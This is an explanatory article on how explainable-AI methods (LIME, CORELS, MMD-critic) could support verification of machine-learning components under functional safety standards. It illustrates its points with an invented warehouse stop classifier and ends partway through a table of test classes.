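# Using LIME, CORELS and MMD-critic to verify safety-critical machine-learning components

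## What safety standards ask of software, and where a trained classifier does not fit

LIME, CORELS and MMD-critic are explainable AI methods that safety engineers have considered using to help check machine-learning components whose failure could injure someone. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) use the term "explainable AI" for methods that give people an interpretable representation of a machine-learning model. Some of these methods explain a single output, and others explain the model as a whole. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complex one near one input. CORELS learns a short list of if-then rules from data, and MMD-critic picks typical and atypical examples from a data set.

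LIME, CORELS and MMD-critic are of interest because safety standards were developed for programs that people write line by line, and a trained model is not written that way. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, examined how far explainable AI could address this mismatch.

### Hazards, requirements and integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of a machine's overall safety that depends on its control systems working correctly. A fence around an industrial robot protects people without any control system. A light curtain that cuts the robot's power when somebody steps through it protects them only as long as its electronics work, so it falls under functional safety. Engineers prefer the fence where possible, and *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), an introductory guide, puts removing a hazard through design first.

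The general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for all industries. ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. Aviation has its own document, DO-178C, which authorities in the United States and Europe use when approving aircraft software.

Under IEC 61508, engineers start by identifying hazards, the situations that could end in injury or death, and assess the risk of each. IEC (2022) gives the example of a powered device that carries a patient. If it moves too fast, a valve closes and brings it to a safe stop. Engineers use hazard analysis to determine what this safety function has to do and risk assessment to determine how well it has to perform.

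The second of these results is a grade. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, with SIL 4 the strictest. ISO 26262 has ASIL A to ASIL D, and engineers choose among them by the severity of the possible injury, the driver's exposure to the situation and the chance of controlling it. In DO-178C, level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic. Each SIL also has a numerical limit on dangerous failures, but for software the grade mainly decides how strict the development has to be. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, explain the idea that sufficiently rigorous development reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. They count 83 software methods in ISO 26262, which marks each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each ASIL.

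ISO 26262 arranges development in a V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V, refining the safety goals into system requirements, then into software requirements, an architecture, a design for each unit and finally code. They then work up the right arm, testing the units, then the units together, then the complete software against its safety requirements. The model works only if engineers can write down each level completely enough to check the next one against it. That assumption is reasonable for most programs, but it causes much of the trouble with machine learning.

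Verification and validation recur at every level of the V. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, explain verification as building the system to its stated requirements, and validation as building a system that suits its intended use. The results of both go into the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

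### The vocabulary of testing, on four lines of code

The following hypothetical program controls a vehicle that must stop when the nearest object is less than 2 metres away (requirement 1) and whenever somebody presses the emergency button (requirement 2).

```
1  command = "go"
2  if distance < 2.0 or button_pressed:
3      command = "stop"
4  return command
```

Verification of this program means checking that it stops the vehicle at 1.9 metres and that the button works. Validation includes checking whether 2 metres is far enough. If a loaded vehicle needs 3 metres to brake, it can hit someone even though the program meets its requirements.

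In a black-box test, the tester looks only at inputs and outputs. For example, she sets the distance to 1.2 metres and expects "stop". In a white-box test, she uses her knowledge of the code. Line 2 contains two conditions that can trigger a stop, so she writes a test for each.

Structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests have exercised, and it has several levels. One test at 1.2 metres, with the button untouched, runs all four lines and so gives full statement coverage. Branch coverage also requires a case in which the condition in line 2 is false, say at 5 metres. Nobody presses the button in either test, so both would still pass if a programmer had connected it to a dead input. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would catch this fault because it requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which here takes a third test, at 5 metres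 with the button pressed.

Aviation standards require MC/DC only for level A software. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for the predecessor of DO-178C, explains why the industry relies on such measures. Nobody had found an objective test measure of software quality, and the statistical methods that work for physical parts do not work for programs. Coverage at least gives testers a criterion for when to stop.

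Traceability is a documented link from each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it, and back. Requirement 2 is linked to the second half of line 2 and to the test with the button. Following the link back from the code shows why that half of the line exists. Code that cannot be traced to a requirement is suspect.

Testers cannot try every possible distance, so they divide the inputs into equivalence classes, sets of inputs that they expect the program to treat alike, and test a few from each. Here, 1.2 metres represents everything below 2, and 5 metres everything above. They also test boundary values, such as 1.99, 2.00 and 2.01 metres, because programmers often make mistakes there. If the programmer had typed "<=" instead of "<", only the test at exactly 2.00 metres would expose the mistake. Testing so few values is justified because nothing in line 2 distinguishes, for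 example, 1.2 metres from 1.3.

### The stop classifier

Now suppose a trained classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, replaces the four lines. This stop classifier, also an invented example, runs in a driverless warehouse vehicle and labels each situation in front of the vehicle "stop" or "go". A situation consists of a camera image and a few readings, such as the vehicle's speed and the distance to the nearest object. The developers have collected 10,000 situations, had people label them, and used them to train and test a neural network. Such a network passes its input through layers of small arithmetic units called neurons, and its behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts.

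Forty of the 10,000 situations show a worker crouching, and the right label for all forty is "stop". A network that mislabeled all forty and got everything else right would have an accuracy of 99.6 percent.

ISO 26262 applies to road vehicles, so it would not govern a warehouse vehicle. However, most of the detailed analysis concerns that standard, and the difficulties largely carry over because ISO 26262 descends from IEC 61508. Morikawa and Matsubara identify four activities that are difficult with learned models: specifying the safety requirements, checking that requirements and implementation are consistent, white-box verification, and managing the quality of the learning process.

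### Specifying the requirements

An obvious requirement for the stop classifier is that the vehicle shall stop whenever a person is in its path. An engineer can easily trace this requirement to the hazard, but it does not define what counts as a person, and the camera provides only pixels.

Salay and Czarnecki work through the same problem for pedestrians. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a person in a wheelchair doesn't meet it, and neither would the crouching worker. A height below 8 feet is a necessary condition, but many things that are not pedestrians also meet it. Writing the definition in formal logic doesn't solve the problem, because the formula then contains "leg" and "torso", which are as hard to define in pixels as "pedestrian".

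Salay and Czarnecki think the labelled situations cannot serve as the specification, because a specification constrains a potentially infinite set of inputs, whereas a training set covers only the examples in it, and the safety-critical cases are often rare. They propose a partial specification together with requirements on the data. The partial specification would contain conditions like the height limit, as well as invariants, such as the rule that a pedestrian must remain a pedestrian when he appears in another part of the image or when it snows.

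Salay and Czarnecki would also have developers first ask whether they need machine learning. Engineers can completely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it with radar or lidar, and this stricter requirement covers pedestrians because every pedestrian is an obstacle. If the function is still useful under the stricter requirement, Salay and Czarnecki would make the programmed solution compulsory. This solution would not work for the warehouse vehicle, which would stop for the pallets it needs to collect.

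Morikawa and Matsubara argue more generally that a learned model's output can vary with the input and the surroundings in ways that make it hard to state preconditions, inputs and expected outputs clearly. The test specification that engineers derive from the requirements is then incomplete too. The difficulty arises because a learned model generalises from a finite set of examples, whereas a conventional program works as its designers specified. The model's output can therefore be wrong even if the developers carried out every step correctly. They read the existing functional safety standards as not allowing safety requirements that include probabilistic behaviour.

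Trained classifiers also undermine the use of equivalence classes in testing. McDermid and colleagues point out that some image-analysis systems misclassify an object after a little noise, undetectable to the human eye, is added to the image. Two camera frames that look identical to the tester may therefore get "stop" and "go". In ordinary code, one test with a crouching worker in good light might represent all such workers. With the stop classifier, the same test is evidence about that one frame and, at best, a reason to expect the same result for similar frames. That expectation will often be right, because models are useful when they generalise beyond their training data, but no line of code guarantees it.

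The literature appears to disagree on this point. Morikawa and Matsubara hold that testers cannot apply equivalence classes and boundary values to learned models. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, list boundary-value analysis among the techniques that apply without modification, on the ground that a black-box technique does not depend on how the component works inside. Both positions are defensible. A tester can put a worker at 1.99 and 2.01 metres and record the output, but she cannot infer from those two results how the model behaves at other distances, which was the reason for choosing boundary values.

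### Checking requirements against the implementation

In the four-line program, the first half of line 2 implemented requirement 1, but no specific part of the stop classifier implements the requirement to stop for people. Whatever the network has learned about people is spread over its weights and mixed with what it has learned about pallets and lighting. Morikawa and Matsubara identify this as the difficulty of the second activity: people can hardly understand the model's internal structure and parameters, so it is hard to keep requirements, design and implementation consistent and to find the root cause of an incorrect output.

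A trained classifier fits the standards even less well when it has to be changed. If the warehouse operator wants the four-line program to stop at 2.5 metres, a programmer changes one number, follows the links from requirement 1, and adapts the few tests that depend on it. The button needs no new analysis beyond a quick rerun. If the developers of the stop classifier add 200 images of crouching workers and retrain it, every weight may change, and the new network may miss a standing worker whom the old one recognised.

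Salay and colleagues trace this to how powerful models learn. Training searches for a good set of weights by local improvement, and many good sets exist, so a second run on the same data can end at a different one. The two resulting models may behave similarly but differ widely in structure, so an engineer cannot assume that an earlier safety assessment still applies. A slightly different training set can also change the internal structure arbitrarily. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that developers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining.

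The standards are adding requirements for software. For the third edition of the software part of IEC 61508, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, IEC (2026) lists new requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a table of management activities, including traceability, for the entire software life cycle.

### White-box verification

The code that runs a neural network is short and repetitive. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the products, often sets negative results to zero, and repeats this layer by layer. A single image runs nearly all of it, so one test would bring statement and branch coverage of the stop classifier close to 100 percent. This would be true whether the image showed a crouching worker or an empty aisle, because the same lines run on different numbers.

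Researchers have responded with coverage measures for the network itself. The simplest is neuron coverage. *TensorFuzz* (2018) gives Pei and colleagues' definition, under which a set of tests is complete if every hidden neuron has a positive value for at least one test. Salay and Czarnecki were hopeful that such measures could serve the same purpose as the structural coverage ISO 26262 requires.

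Later results on neuron coverage are less encouraging. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly full neuron coverage, and reports unusual behaviour in corner cases that were found only by testing beyond that point. If the stop classifier were as easy to cover, 25 situations drawn at random from the 10,000 would reach nearly full coverage, yet about nine in ten such samples would contain no crouching worker.

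*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) reviews several finer measures, including an adaptation of MC/DC and k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range of values into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. *NPC* (2022) explains that a coarse criterion misses parts of the network's decision logic, while a very fine one needs a huge number of inputs. The paper's more basic complaint is that nobody can readily tell how the outputs of neurons reflect the decision logic. Coverage of line 2 was informative because a person could read that line, but a test that activates a neuron shows only, so far as anyone knows, that the neuron was active.

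Morikawa and Matsubara therefore say that exhaustive white-box testing and review are what make the third activity difficult, whether developers are verifying single units or units together. Developers could skip this testing and review and rely on validation and integration tests of the whole system, but Morikawa and Matsubara doubt that quality would then be sufficient.

### Managing the learning process

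Conventional software development gets its rigour from practices the industry has established over decades, such as coding rules, design reviews and change records. Jia and colleagues divide the development of a learned model into data management, algorithm selection, learning, and verification and validation. Developers repeat these phases instead of working through the V-model once.

Some faults in this loop have no counterpart in programming. Those that Salay and Czarnecki list include training images taken from a different camera angle than the system uses, surroundings that change slowly after deployment, and a training objective that ignores safety. Such an objective would penalize the stop classifier equally for halting in front of a pallet and for driving at a worker. A reviewer who saw only the finished network might miss all of these faults.

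Morikawa and Matsubara say the fourth activity is difficult because learning methods are diverse and flexible, and because no standardised process existed for avoiding or reducing high risk during learning and relearning. Standards for AI are now appearing, and a draft third edition of IEC 61508 from the British standards body BSI refers to one of them, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for additional requirements on some kinds of AI software.

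### Which methods need a model that people can read

ISO 26262 lists 34 techniques for single software units, and Salay and colleagues judged about 40 percent of them inapplicable to machine learning. Many of these are rules about code, such as a ban on using one variable name for two purposes, which has no meaning for a set of weights. Black-box techniques and fault injection remained the most applicable. In fault injection, testers deliberately damage a component, here by breaking connections or changing weights at random. Most of the highly recommended techniques that remained usable belonged to the lower ASILs, which cover lower risks.

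A year later, Salay and Czarnecki separated two causes of the trouble, the lack of a complete specification and the lack of a model that people can interpret. For each ASIL, they gave a method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it and 1 if the standard recommends it. They then divided the total weight of the methods that remain usable by the total weight of all methods, and averaged the results over the four levels.

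| Situation | Verification methods that remain | Testing methods that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, no readable model | 26% | 97% |

An unreadable model hardly affects testing, as long as the testers know what output to expect, but it lowers the score for verification by three quarters. These scores measure how much of the standard's list remains usable, not how many faults engineers would miss. They also don't cover the stop classifier, which has neither a complete specification nor a readable model.

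The losses are easier to understand from the individual verification methods for software units.

| ISO 26262 method | What Salay and Czarnecki find for a trained model |
|---|---|
| Walk-through, inspection | People do this by hand and must be able to read the model |
| Semi-formal verification | Possible in part, for example through an efficient search for inputs that produce wrong outputs |
| Formal verification | Requires a proof that the partial specification follows from the trained model |
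| Control-flow and data-flow analysis | Specific to code, though engineers may extract something similar, such as the control flow of a decision tree |
| Static code analysis | Turns into checking properties of the model, or using explainable AI to obtain explanations of its outputs |
| Semantic code analysis | Engineers translate the model into an equivalent form that tools can analyse, and nobody has to read the original |

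Walk-through and inspection are the clearest cases where engineers need a readable model, but Salay and Czarnecki note that engineers must also understand an implementation to interpret the results of formal verification or static analysis. They add that reading can help even without a specification, since everybody is an expert on recognising pedestrians and would notice bad logic in a pedestrian classifier if they could follow its reasoning.

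Two of the proposed additions to the standard follow from this. The first would require developers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can still do the job, and to justify in the safety case any model that is harder to interpret than necessary. The second would require them to establish, after a test, why the classifier passed or failed. The stop classifier might label all forty crouching workers correctly because the photographer happened to take those pictures in one brightly lit aisle, and the passes would then be little evidence that it works elsewhere.

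Finding the reason requires an explanation. Some systems learn to explain an output by producing the justification a person might give for it. A layman may find this justification easier to follow, but Salay and Czarnecki rule it out as a basis for assurance because it does not describe what the model did.

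## Which method can help with which activity

Morikawa and Matsubara graded LIME, CORELS and MMD-critic on each of the four difficult activities. They also graded their own documented learning process and prototype selection, a method by Jacob Bien and Robert Tibshirani that finds training examples to represent each class.

| Method | Specifying requirements | Checking consistency | White-box verification | Managing the learning process |
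|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | no | no | partial | no |
| CORELS | partial | partial | partial | no |
| Prototype selection | partial | partial | no | no |
| MMD-critic | partial | partial | no | no |
| Documented learning process | no | no | no | full |

These grades are brief expert judgements. Morikawa and Matsubara ran no experiment, and they don't define how much a method has to contribute to be graded "partial". They explain only some of the grades.

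### The reasons behind the grades

LIME gets its one "partial" because it shows how a component arrived at an output under specific conditions, which gives testers a limited kind of white-box test. Morikawa and Matsubara don't rate it higher because there are far too many conditions to examine this way. They give no reason for LIME's other grades. The "no" for consistency is surprising, since they count finding the root cause of an incorrect output as part of that activity, and an explanation of that output seems a natural place to start.

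CORELS has the best grades of the four explanation methods. Morikawa and Matsubara believe that engineers could use its rule list, in which the first rule that applies decides the output, to specify requirements if they can describe those requirements as an optimisation problem similar to the one CORELS solves. The "partial" for consistency depends on highly reliable tools to keep the rule list and the trained model in agreement, and no such tools existed in 2020. The paper gives no separate reason for the "partial" in white-box verification.

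The grades for prototype selection and MMD-critic have the least support. Morikawa and Matsubara describe what the methods produce, but they don't explain how typical or atypical examples would help with requirements or consistency. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) suggest a possible link to requirements in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, where they argue that the data encode the requirements developers want the model to meet. On this view, a reviewer who finds a crouching worker labelled "go" has found an error in the requirements for the stop classifier. Morikawa and Matsubara do say that the model's outputs and weights remain difficult to validate, which could explain the "no" for white-box verification.

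None of the explanation methods is credited with helping to manage the learning process. Morikawa and Matsubara think this activity needs its own process, and they adapt one from Automotive SPICE, a software development framework widely used in the car industry. Developers would record evidence for every practice in the process and explain to independent authorities that they had followed it. One practice is to document the links between the requirements and the model's architecture, so the "no" for consistency again needs an explanation. The likely reason is that the architecture covers choices such as the number of layers, but the difficulty is in what the network has learned.

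### The proposal to combine CORELS and LIME

Morikawa and Matsubara suggest, as "just one possibility", that engineers could treat a CORELS rule list as a preliminary specification. Testers could then derive equivalence classes and boundary values from the list, which they cannot do from the trained model. Adding LIME might further improve the first three activities. The proposal depends on reliable support tools that have yet to be developed, and Morikawa and Matsubara leave the details to future work. They give this approach the highest difficulty score when comparing it with other safety concepts, such as a separate safety monitor, because explainable AI would have to improve first.

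Suppose a rule list for the stop classifier begins with "if the nearest object is less than 2 metres away, stop". Testers can choose situations on either side of 2 metres and treat everything below it as one equivalence class. But situations that are equivalent for the rule list may not be equivalent for the network, which could respond differently to a standing worker and a crouching worker who are both 1.5 metres away. Testers can use the rule list to determine the expected output in both cases, but passing one test would not show that the network passes the other.

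An expert interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels et al., 2024) raised the same difficulty. The expert added that conventional testing assumes a competent programmer whose mistakes will not be completely unpredictable, whereas nobody programmed a trained model's decisions.

### Explaining a model, replacing it, or describing its data

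The grades in the table don't show that the methods examine different things. LIME queries a finished model, CORELS trains a new model from labelled data, and MMD-critic in its basic form analyses only the data.

Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, make the same distinction in the toolkit they built at IBM. They separate methods that explain a data set, methods that train a readable model directly from labelled data, and "post-hoc" methods that explain a model after training. They place LIME among the post-hoc methods that explain single outputs. The toolkit does not contain CORELS or MMD-critic. Its closest method to CORELS is BRCG, which learns a small logical rule from labelled data, and its closest to MMD-critic is ProtoDash, which selects examples that summarise a data set.

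Suppose the stop classifier wrongly labels 12 of the 40 crouching workers "go". An engineer who applies LIME to one of these 12 situations may learn which parts of the image counted towards "go". But she has to know about the error already or come across it by chance.

Training CORELS on the 10,000 labelled situations cannot reveal the network's errors, because CORELS never receives the network's outputs. The labels for all 40 workers are "stop", and CORELS would produce the same rule list whatever the network predicted.

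MMD-critic might pick out a crouching worker as a criticism, meaning an example from a region that the chosen typical examples represent badly. This means such situations are unusual in the data. To find out whether the network handles them correctly, an engineer still has to run it on them and compare the outputs with the labels.

She can also train the rule list on the network's outputs instead of the labels, which makes it a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates a complex one. Arya and colleagues describe this use for BRCG. The rule list is then evidence about the network only to the extent that the two agree, and they can agree in most situations but disagree in the ones that matter most. A list that labelled all 40 crouching workers "stop" and matched the network everywhere else would agree with it in 99.88 percent of situations but reproduce none of the network's 12 errors.

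The distinction also affects how to read the grades for CORELS. If a rule list performs well enough to replace the network, engineers can read the entire decision logic, so "partial" seems too low for white-box verification. If the network stays in the vehicle, "partial" seems generous, because testing the rule list does not test the network. Morikawa and Matsubara appear to assume that the network stays, since they discuss keeping the rule list consistent with a separate model.

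### Choosing a method

Practitioners don't always choose a method based on what they need to know. The experts Fresz and colleagues interviewed found it hard to identify the right method among so many, and said people often pick one that is easy to implement. SHAP is a common choice for this reason. Like LIME, it scores how much each input feature contributed to an output. The interviewees used it even though they knew it had been criticized and doubted its reliability.

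Arya and colleagues offer a small decision tree. Its questions include whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, one output or the whole model, and whether the model itself should be readable or needs a separate explanation. A similar procedure for choosing among LIME, CORELS and MMD-critic starts with the question to be answered, followed by the kind of input and whether the model is already fixed.

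| Question | Kind of input | Is the model already fixed? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which situations are typical of the data, and which are unusual? | Table, image or text, given a sensible measure of similarity | Makes no difference | MMD-critic |
| Could a short list of rules do the job? | Table of categories | No | CORELS, trained on the labels |
| Which rules roughly describe the whole model? | Table of categories | Yes | CORELS, trained on the model's outputs |
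| Why did the model give this output? | Table, image or text | Yes | LIME |

CORELS is difficult to use for the stop classifier because part of each situation is a camera image, and CORELS needs columns with a limited number of values, such as "person visible: yes or no". A person or another program has to fill in these columns, and an engineer who wants to rely on the rule list must also check how reliably they did so.

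Explaining one model may require several methods, because people ask different questions about it. Arya and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that uses a model to recommend approving or refusing loans. A loan officer who wants to check one approval could look at similar customers whose loans the bank also approved. A refused applicant wants to know which details of their profile to change, and an executive wants to know whether the model generally relies on justifiable factors. Following the tree, the executive would use a surrogate model, the applicant an explanation based on features, and the loan officer ProtoDash, which is an example-based method. Such methods can therefore help to explain single outputs as well as data sets.

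### Later assessments

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and found that researchers mostly studied explainability and verification separately. Several later works connect explanation methods with particular assurance activities, and they agree most about using these methods to find errors.

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts on AI and certification in early 2024, all from their own professional networks in the German-speaking countries. The experts saw high potential for explainable AI in checking a model's plausibility, discovering bias and errors, and understanding data, but little potential in assuring safety. Some expected it to have only a minor influence on certification, while others thought it should provide one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification.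 *Explainable AI* (2026) also recommends plausibility checks for certification, in particular checking whether a model relies on physically meaningful features or on spurious correlations. Both sources are consistent with LIME's rating of "partial" for white-box verification.

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed mapping in *Output Type Before Quality*. They derived 19 criteria from three standards documents for road vehicles and a guide to assuring machine learning, and arranged them in seven stages from identifying hazards to investigating incidents. They then asked whether a method's type of output could meet each criterion at all, however good the implementation. They scored SHAP, but not LIME, CORELS or MMD-critic.

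One criterion requires a directed path of cause and effect from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour. SHAP fails it because a ranked list of features contains no such path. LIME also produces a list of weighted features, so it would presumably fail too. Only the structural causal model, a graph whose arrows show what affects what, failed none of the 19 criteria. It scored 8 out of 8 for identifying hazards, while the best non-causal method scored 3. Priyadershi and colleagues found SHAP admissible for defining safety requirements and for verification. If the same holds for LIME, this supports the 2020 grade for verification but contradicts the "no" for requirements.

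Priyadershi and colleagues again conclude that causal methods are necessary for managing data. This does not rule out MMD-critic, because the only example-based method they scored was the counterfactual explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for the output to change. They also interpret the standards strictly, taking "causal" evidence to mean evidence of what would happen if somebody intervened, and acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. An engineer can check whether crouching workers are rare in the training data by counting them, without a causal graph, and MMD-critic may help her notice them if she hasn't thought to check.

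Priyadershi and colleagues also tried SHAP and a causal model on a driving system, using 1,996 recorded clips that they disturbed in seven ways, for example with fog or added brightness. Their fitted causal model contained a path to the vehicle's trajectory from only three of the seven disturbances, although a simple comparison of clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven. They separately examined failures in which the trajectory shifted by more than a metre while the system's stated reasoning stayed the same. SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five features in 52.9 percent of the matched cases.

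This result gives some support to using LIME to search for the root cause of an error, although LIME got a "no" for consistency in 2020. Priyadershi and colleagues accept feature rankings for screening, as long as nobody presents them as the causal evidence that the standards require. They assigned all the scores themselves, and plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring without seeing the original results.

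Explanation methods may also be useful after development. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov et al., 2024) proposes a framework in which readable surrogate models monitor a self-driving car's perception and planning modules while it drives. Morikawa and Matsubara did not grade this use because they treat monitoring as a separate safety concept.

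## Drafting requirements with a CORELS rule list

Morikawa and Matsubara suggested using a CORELS rule list as a preliminary specification, but how far engineers can rely on one depends on which rules CORELS puts into a list and which it leaves out. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, developed the algorithm for decisions that people should be able to check, and tried it on data from the American justice system. One of their lists predicts whether a defendant will face a new charge within two years:

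```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male:           yes
else if age is 21–22 and priors are 2–3:   yes
else if priors are above 3:                yes
else:                                      no
```

"Priors" are earlier convictions. The first rule that applies determines the prediction, so a 19-year-old man with five priors gets "yes" from the top rule, and the rule about priors above 3 is not checked. A 30-year-old with one prior meets none of the conditions and gets the default, "no". The list has three rules, not counting the default.

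### How CORELS finds a list

CORELS works only with features that are either true or false, so an engineer who wants to use a number, such as a distance, has to divide it into bands first. A separate program then combines the features into conditions, such as "age is 18–20 and sex is male", a step that Angelino and colleagues call mining. From six attributes of the defendants, they obtained about 122 conditions with one or two parts each. CORELS only selects conditions from this pool and puts them in order. Each rule predicts the majority label of the training cases that reach it and meet its condition, and the default is the majority label of the cases left over.

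CORELS looks for the list with the lowest score, where

score = share of training cases labelled wrongly + λ × number of rules.

The developer chooses the constant λ (lambda). At λ = 0.01, each rule raises a list's score by as much as mislabelling 1 percent of the cases, so CORELS adds a rule only if doing so removes at least that many errors. If a three-rule list for the stop classifier mislabels 400 of the 10,000 situations, its score is 0.04 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.07.

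Trying every list is impractical. With 122 conditions there are about 25 billion lists of up to five rules, and Angelino and colleagues estimate that a laptop would need nine hours to evaluate them. Lists of up to ten rules would take 21 million years. Instead, CORELS evaluated 28 million partial lists in about 36 seconds.

CORELS saves this time with a technique called branch and bound. It begins with an empty list and adds one rule at a time. Because the first rule that applies to a case decides its label, later rules cannot change the label of any case that an earlier rule has captured. Every longer list that begins the same way therefore keeps the errors made so far, and the penalty for length can only grow. Those errors plus λ times the number of rules so far give a lower bound on the score of any list that begins this way.

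Suppose CORELS has already found the list that scores 0.07, and now examines two rules that mislabel 550 of the situations they capture. The lower bound is 0.055 + 0.02 = 0.075, so CORELS can discard these two rules and every list that begins with them. If they mislabelled only 420, the bound would be 0.062, which is below 0.07. But the 0.01 penalty for a third rule would raise the bound to at least 0.072, so CORELS can still skip every extension of these two rules. The score of 0.07 also limits the optimal list to seven rules, because eight rules would score at least 0.08 even with no errors.

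Two further bounds made the largest difference in the experiments. The first applies when rule lists contain the same conditions in different orders. They capture the same cases, so CORELS keeps only the best order. The second concerns cases that have identical features but different labels. Suppose nobody had recorded posture, and the 40 crouching workers had the same entries in every column as 300 cardboard boxes labelled "go". Every rule list would have to give all 340 the same label, and the most accurate choice would mislabel the 40 workers. CORELS counts such unavoidable errors in advance. Without this bound, the search on the recidivism data used up about 250 GB of memory and had not finished after more than two hours.

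An engineer can run the same check before learning a rule list. If situations with identical entries have different labels, either some labels are wrong or a column is missing.

### What the certificate of optimality covers

The search ends when no remaining partial list could lead to a lower score. CORELS then returns the best list with a certificate of optimality, which means that no other list built from the mined conditions has a lower score on the training data at the chosen λ.

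The certificate does not cover performance on new cases or rule out that a different kind of model would do better. It also depends on the labels. If people had mistakenly labelled half of the crouching workers "go", CORELS would still find and certify the optimal list for those labels. The score counts a needless stop and a collision as equal errors, so a certified list can be unsafe.

The certificate does rule out an incomplete search as the reason for poor results. If the best three-rule list for the stop classifier is wrong in 4 percent of situations, the engineer knows that a longer search would not find a better one. To improve on it, she has to add columns, accept more rules or use another kind of model. Angelino and colleagues argue similarly that developers can find out with certainty how well a rule list would do before they resort to a black-box model. Knowing this would help developers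 meet Salay and Czarnecki's proposed requirement to justify any model that is harder to interpret than necessary.

### Accuracy, stability and run time

Angelino and colleagues used three data sets. The recidivism data cover 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, 46 percent of whom faced a new charge within two years. The other two come from police stops in New York and were used to predict whether officers would find a weapon on someone they frisked or searched. One has 325,800 records, with weapons found in about 3 percent, and the other has 29,595, with weapons found in about 5 percent. The researchers used tenfold cross-validation, splitting the data into ten parts and testing on each part in turn after training on the other nine.

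On the recidivism data, CORELS was right in 66.5 percent of test cases. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict recidivism, was right in 66.0 percent. Eight other learning algorithms, including random forests and support vector machines, did not differ significantly from CORELS either. Using a short, readable list therefore did not reduce accuracy here. The list was optimal for its training data, but it still misclassified about one person in three.

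The weapon data are closer to a safety problem because the cases that matter are rare. On the larger set, the CORELS lists flagged well under a quarter of the police stops and found at least 40 percent of the weapons on average, and the best list found more than half. They did better than a simple scoring rule other researchers had proposed for police officers. But a classifier that decides when a machine must stop would be useless if it missed half of the people in the machine's path, so a safety engineer can't accept a rule list just because it is competitive with other methods.

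Cross-validation also shows how much a list depends on the training data. At λ = 0.02, all ten training sets of the recidivism data produced the same single rule, which predicts "yes" for more than three priors. At λ = 0.005, seven produced the three rules shown above, in varying order. The other three added a rule that predicts "yes" for people aged 23 to 25 with two or three priors. A 24-year-old with two priors would therefore get "no" from seven lists and "yes" from three, even though all ten lists are certifiably optimal for their training sets. An engineer drafting requirements should learn the list several times on different parts of the data and treat any rule that appears in only some of the lists as an open question.

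The run time depends strongly on λ. The following averages are for the smaller set of weapon data, with 46 conditions.

| λ | Time until CORELS found the optimal list | Total time, including the proof | Rules in the optimal list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds | 3 |
| 0.0025 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds | 6 to 10 |

CORELS spends most of its time proving that no better rule list exists. A user who stops it early still gets the best list found so far and a limit on how far its score can be from the optimum.

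### From a rule list to requirements and tests

Morikawa and Matsubara don't describe a procedure, but one with four steps follows from how CORELS works.

1. Engineers choose the columns and thresholds, starting from the hazard analysis. For the warehouse vehicle, these would include distance, speed and whether a person is visible.
2. They mine the conditions, choose λ and learn the list, preferably on several parts of the data.
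3. Experts on the vehicle and the warehouse review every rule, the default, and the recorded situations that each rule labels wrongly.
4. Testers divide the inputs into equivalence classes according to the reviewed list and choose boundary values.

Suppose the second step produces this list for the stop classifier:

```
if the nearest object is closer than 2 m:                          stop
else if it is closer than 4 m and an upright person is visible:    stop
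else if it is closer than 4 m and the speed is above 1.5 m/s:      stop
else:                                                              go
```

A warehouse manager who reviews the top rule might ask how the vehicle can pick up a pallet if it always stops 2 metres short. The developers may have recorded situations only while the vehicle was driving between aisles, not while it was loading. In that case, the rule is a reasonable draft for driving but wrong for loading, and the requirement has to state which of the two it covers. CORELS cannot find this gap because its data doesn't include loading.

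The default needs especially careful review because it applies to every situation that no rule covers, including ones nobody thought of. CORELS chose "go" here because most of the leftover situations had that label. A safety engineer may prefer "stop", in which case the list needs explicit rules for when the vehicle may move. The certificate no longer applies to the edited list.

Testers deriving equivalence classes must remember that each rule applies only to situations that no rule above it matches. An upright person at 1.5 metres belongs to the class of the top rule. The default covers two classes, since the vehicle may go either when everything is far away or when it is moving slowly and no upright person is near.

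| Situations in the class | Expected output | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest object closer than 2 m | stop | Box at 1.2 m, 0.5 m/s |
| From 2 m to just under 4 m, upright person visible | stop | Standing worker at 3 m, 0.5 m/s |
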